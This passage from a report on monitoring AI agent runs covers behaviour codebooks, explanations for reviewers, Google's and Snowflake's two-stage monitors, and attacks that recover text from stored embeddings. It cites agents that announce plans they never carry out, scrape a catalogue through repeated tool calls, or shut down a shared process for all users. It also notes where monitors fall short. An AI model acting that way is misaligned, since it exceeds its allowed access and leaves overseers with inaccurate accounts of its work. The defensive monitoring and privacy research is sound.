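The paper's summary mentions six collections of runs, but the 73% to 91% range comes from these three. GPT-5 decided which categories matched, so the percentages depend on its judgement. On GAIA, the codebook recovered almost three quarters of the experts' categories but explained only 58% of the individual failures, so it must have missed some common categories.

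Some of the categories without a human match seem useful, such as one for agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out. For agents that use websites, clicking a visible button correlated with success, but clicking it and then finishing without checking the result correlated with failure. An embedding of the click can't show this, because the problem is a step the agent didn't take.

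The stopping rule is less suitable for rare dangers. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000 and the process stops after 200 runs, the chance that at least one of those runs shows it is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Lu and colleagues recommend the method for studying stored runs, not for checking each run as it happens, because it needs many model calls per run.

Categories built from one company's data also make comparisons difficult, because another company's clusters will be different. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a fixed vocabulary of 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories, based on how research papers describe agents. A language model uses it to label each run. In samples of 100 runs per agent, "executing" made up 29.5% of the labelled behaviour for SWE-Agent, a programming agent, and 17.3% for HyperAgent, which does similar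 work. Such profiles are good for comparing agents but less suitable for security, because the labels, like DeepLog's keys, can leave out who received an email.

### Giving a reviewer a reason

Reviewers need more than an anomaly score of 0.4 to know what to check. For the email in the invoice run, a useful alert would show the clerk's request, the three most similar past emails with their recipients, the page where the new address appears, and a note that the agent had never written to this address before. Software can assemble all this from the stored records without a language model.

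Explaining a whole cluster is harder. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from IBM that could help. The software embeds and clusters the outputs of one stage of an agent's work. A language model then compares 20 examples from each cluster and picks out features that differ, such as who does something, what they do it to, and under what condition. The software turns these features into yes-or-no values and trains a decision tree to predict the cluster from them. For the invoice agent, the tree might separate one group of emails from the rest because the recipient is outside the company and the text mentions no order number.

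The method checks its explanations by testing the tree on data it wasn't trained on. If the F1 score is below 0.6, the software discards the features because they don't reliably account for the difference. IBM's researchers built the method to improve agents' instructions and measured how well the agents did afterwards, but they didn't test whether the explanations help a person review alerts.

A sparse autoencoder could make the vector itself more readable. It approximates an embedding $x$ as

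$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction learned from many embeddings, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. People or a language model can name a direction by looking at the texts for which its strength is highest. An alert could then list the few active features, perhaps "email", "invoice" and "instruction from a web page". Each name is only a guess until someone tests it on new texts.

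### Google's and Snowflake's two-stage monitoring

Two large vendors describe systems in which a lightweight first stage selects runs for a more capable model to review. The evidence for each system is the vendor's own account, and neither vendor documents using embeddings.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to look for outliers. A reasoning model then examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer can analyse individual tool calls. The analysis runs outside the agent's normal operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action may be finished before it is detected. An application can use the findings to block later tool calls.

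Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* reported in September 2026 that the system was in private preview, and gave an example. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The first layer detects the number of calls. The second classifies this as systematic scraping, reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool. The explanation makes the alert easy to understand, but an employee checking the stock might make the same request, so whether the alert is right depends on what that user is allowed to do.

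Snowflake, a data-storage company, has published figures on this problem. It reviewed 610 flagged sessions from its own staff and confirmed 21 detections. Another 2 were possible detections, 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised engineering or security work. Precision was therefore at least $21/610 = 3.4\%$, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved cases were real. That roughly matches the earlier base-rate calculation. Snowflake says that these figures don't represent accuracy in production. The review also covered only sessions that the detector had flagged, so it can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

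Most false alarms were legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews and permission checks. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which alerts were real. Reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person had permission.

In another account of its monitoring, Snowflake describes two stages: a small model that screens every run and a reasoning model that gets more context. Each decision comes with evidence, a short reason and a confidence score. In a trial with about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the detector initially found risky activity by every user. It raised no alerts once it took into account that they had permission. In a second trial, with about 12,000 runs from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real problem in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared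 workspace. The other two were normal software development.

Snowflake now processes about 18,000 runs a day this way and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36 a day, which a small team could review. Embeddings could fit into the first stage, where scoring every run with little compute matters most, but neither company's results show how well that would work.

### Storing the vectors

Vectors can take up more space than the text they represent. A 2,000-character step needs about 2 kilobytes as plain English text, while its vector of 3,072 numbers needs 12 kilobytes.

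Quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, saves space without changing the encoder. Using one byte per number instead of four would reduce the 2.5 terabytes for a million runs of 100 steps to about 0.6. A company could also keep every vector for a few months and after that keep only the cluster centres, the daily counts and a selection of steps. It would then have to encode the text of the old steps again to sort them by vector into a new map.

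### Recovering text from an embedding

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is unsafe to treat embeddings as anonymous, as some companies do because a list of numbers looks meaningless. Their method, vec2text, trains a model to reconstruct a text from its vector. It then encodes the reconstruction with the encoder that produced the original vector, and a second model compares the two vectors and corrects the text. Repeating this brings the reconstruction closer to the original.

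With one encoder, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated that test with the original models and got 94%. Longer texts were much harder to recover, and with an OpenAI encoder both studies recovered only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. With the same encoder, Seputis and Langerak also recovered 36% of the easiest passwords in a leaked collection and 4% of the hardest, although the models had not been trained on passwords.

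Text can also be recovered from the embeddings of more recent encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters in November 2026. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health requests, 24.5% of general requests and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. With Mistral's mistral-embed, the figures were 31.6%, 18.5% and 7.0%. The health texts were ordinary chatbot requests, not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess.

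Recovery rates could be higher than these figures, since Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and didn't explore several guesses at once. Counting only exact matches also understates the risk, because a reconstruction with one wrong digit in the invoice number could still reveal who paid whom. But many steps in a trace are much longer than 80 characters or contain code, which should make them harder to recover this way, so short emails and search queries are probably the most exposed.

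An attacker doesn't need much inside knowledge. Training models to attack text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, and the trained models could then be used on any vectors from that encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer attack, *Zero2Text*, that needs no such training. The attacker only needs to be able to send texts to the encoder, which anyone with an account can do if the encoder is commercial. These attacks are harder if only the company can use the encoder, unless the attacker also obtains some texts with their vectors.

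Quantisation saves space and offers some protection against attackers who try to recover the original text from its vectors. Seputis and Langerak tested it on five collections with one byte per number. Search quality barely changed. On a scale of 100, the overlap between the recovered and original wording fell from 59.1 to 19.0 in one collection, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 in another. The attacking models were trained on unquantised vectors, so an attacker who trained on quantised ones might do better.

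Stored vectors therefore need the same protection as the text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules that suit the original text. If a customer asks a company to delete an invoice, the company should delete the vectors of every step that contained the invoice and any samples of those steps kept to explain a cluster. The company can also replace passwords and account numbers with placeholders before encoding, and restrict access to the separate fields that hold the original values.
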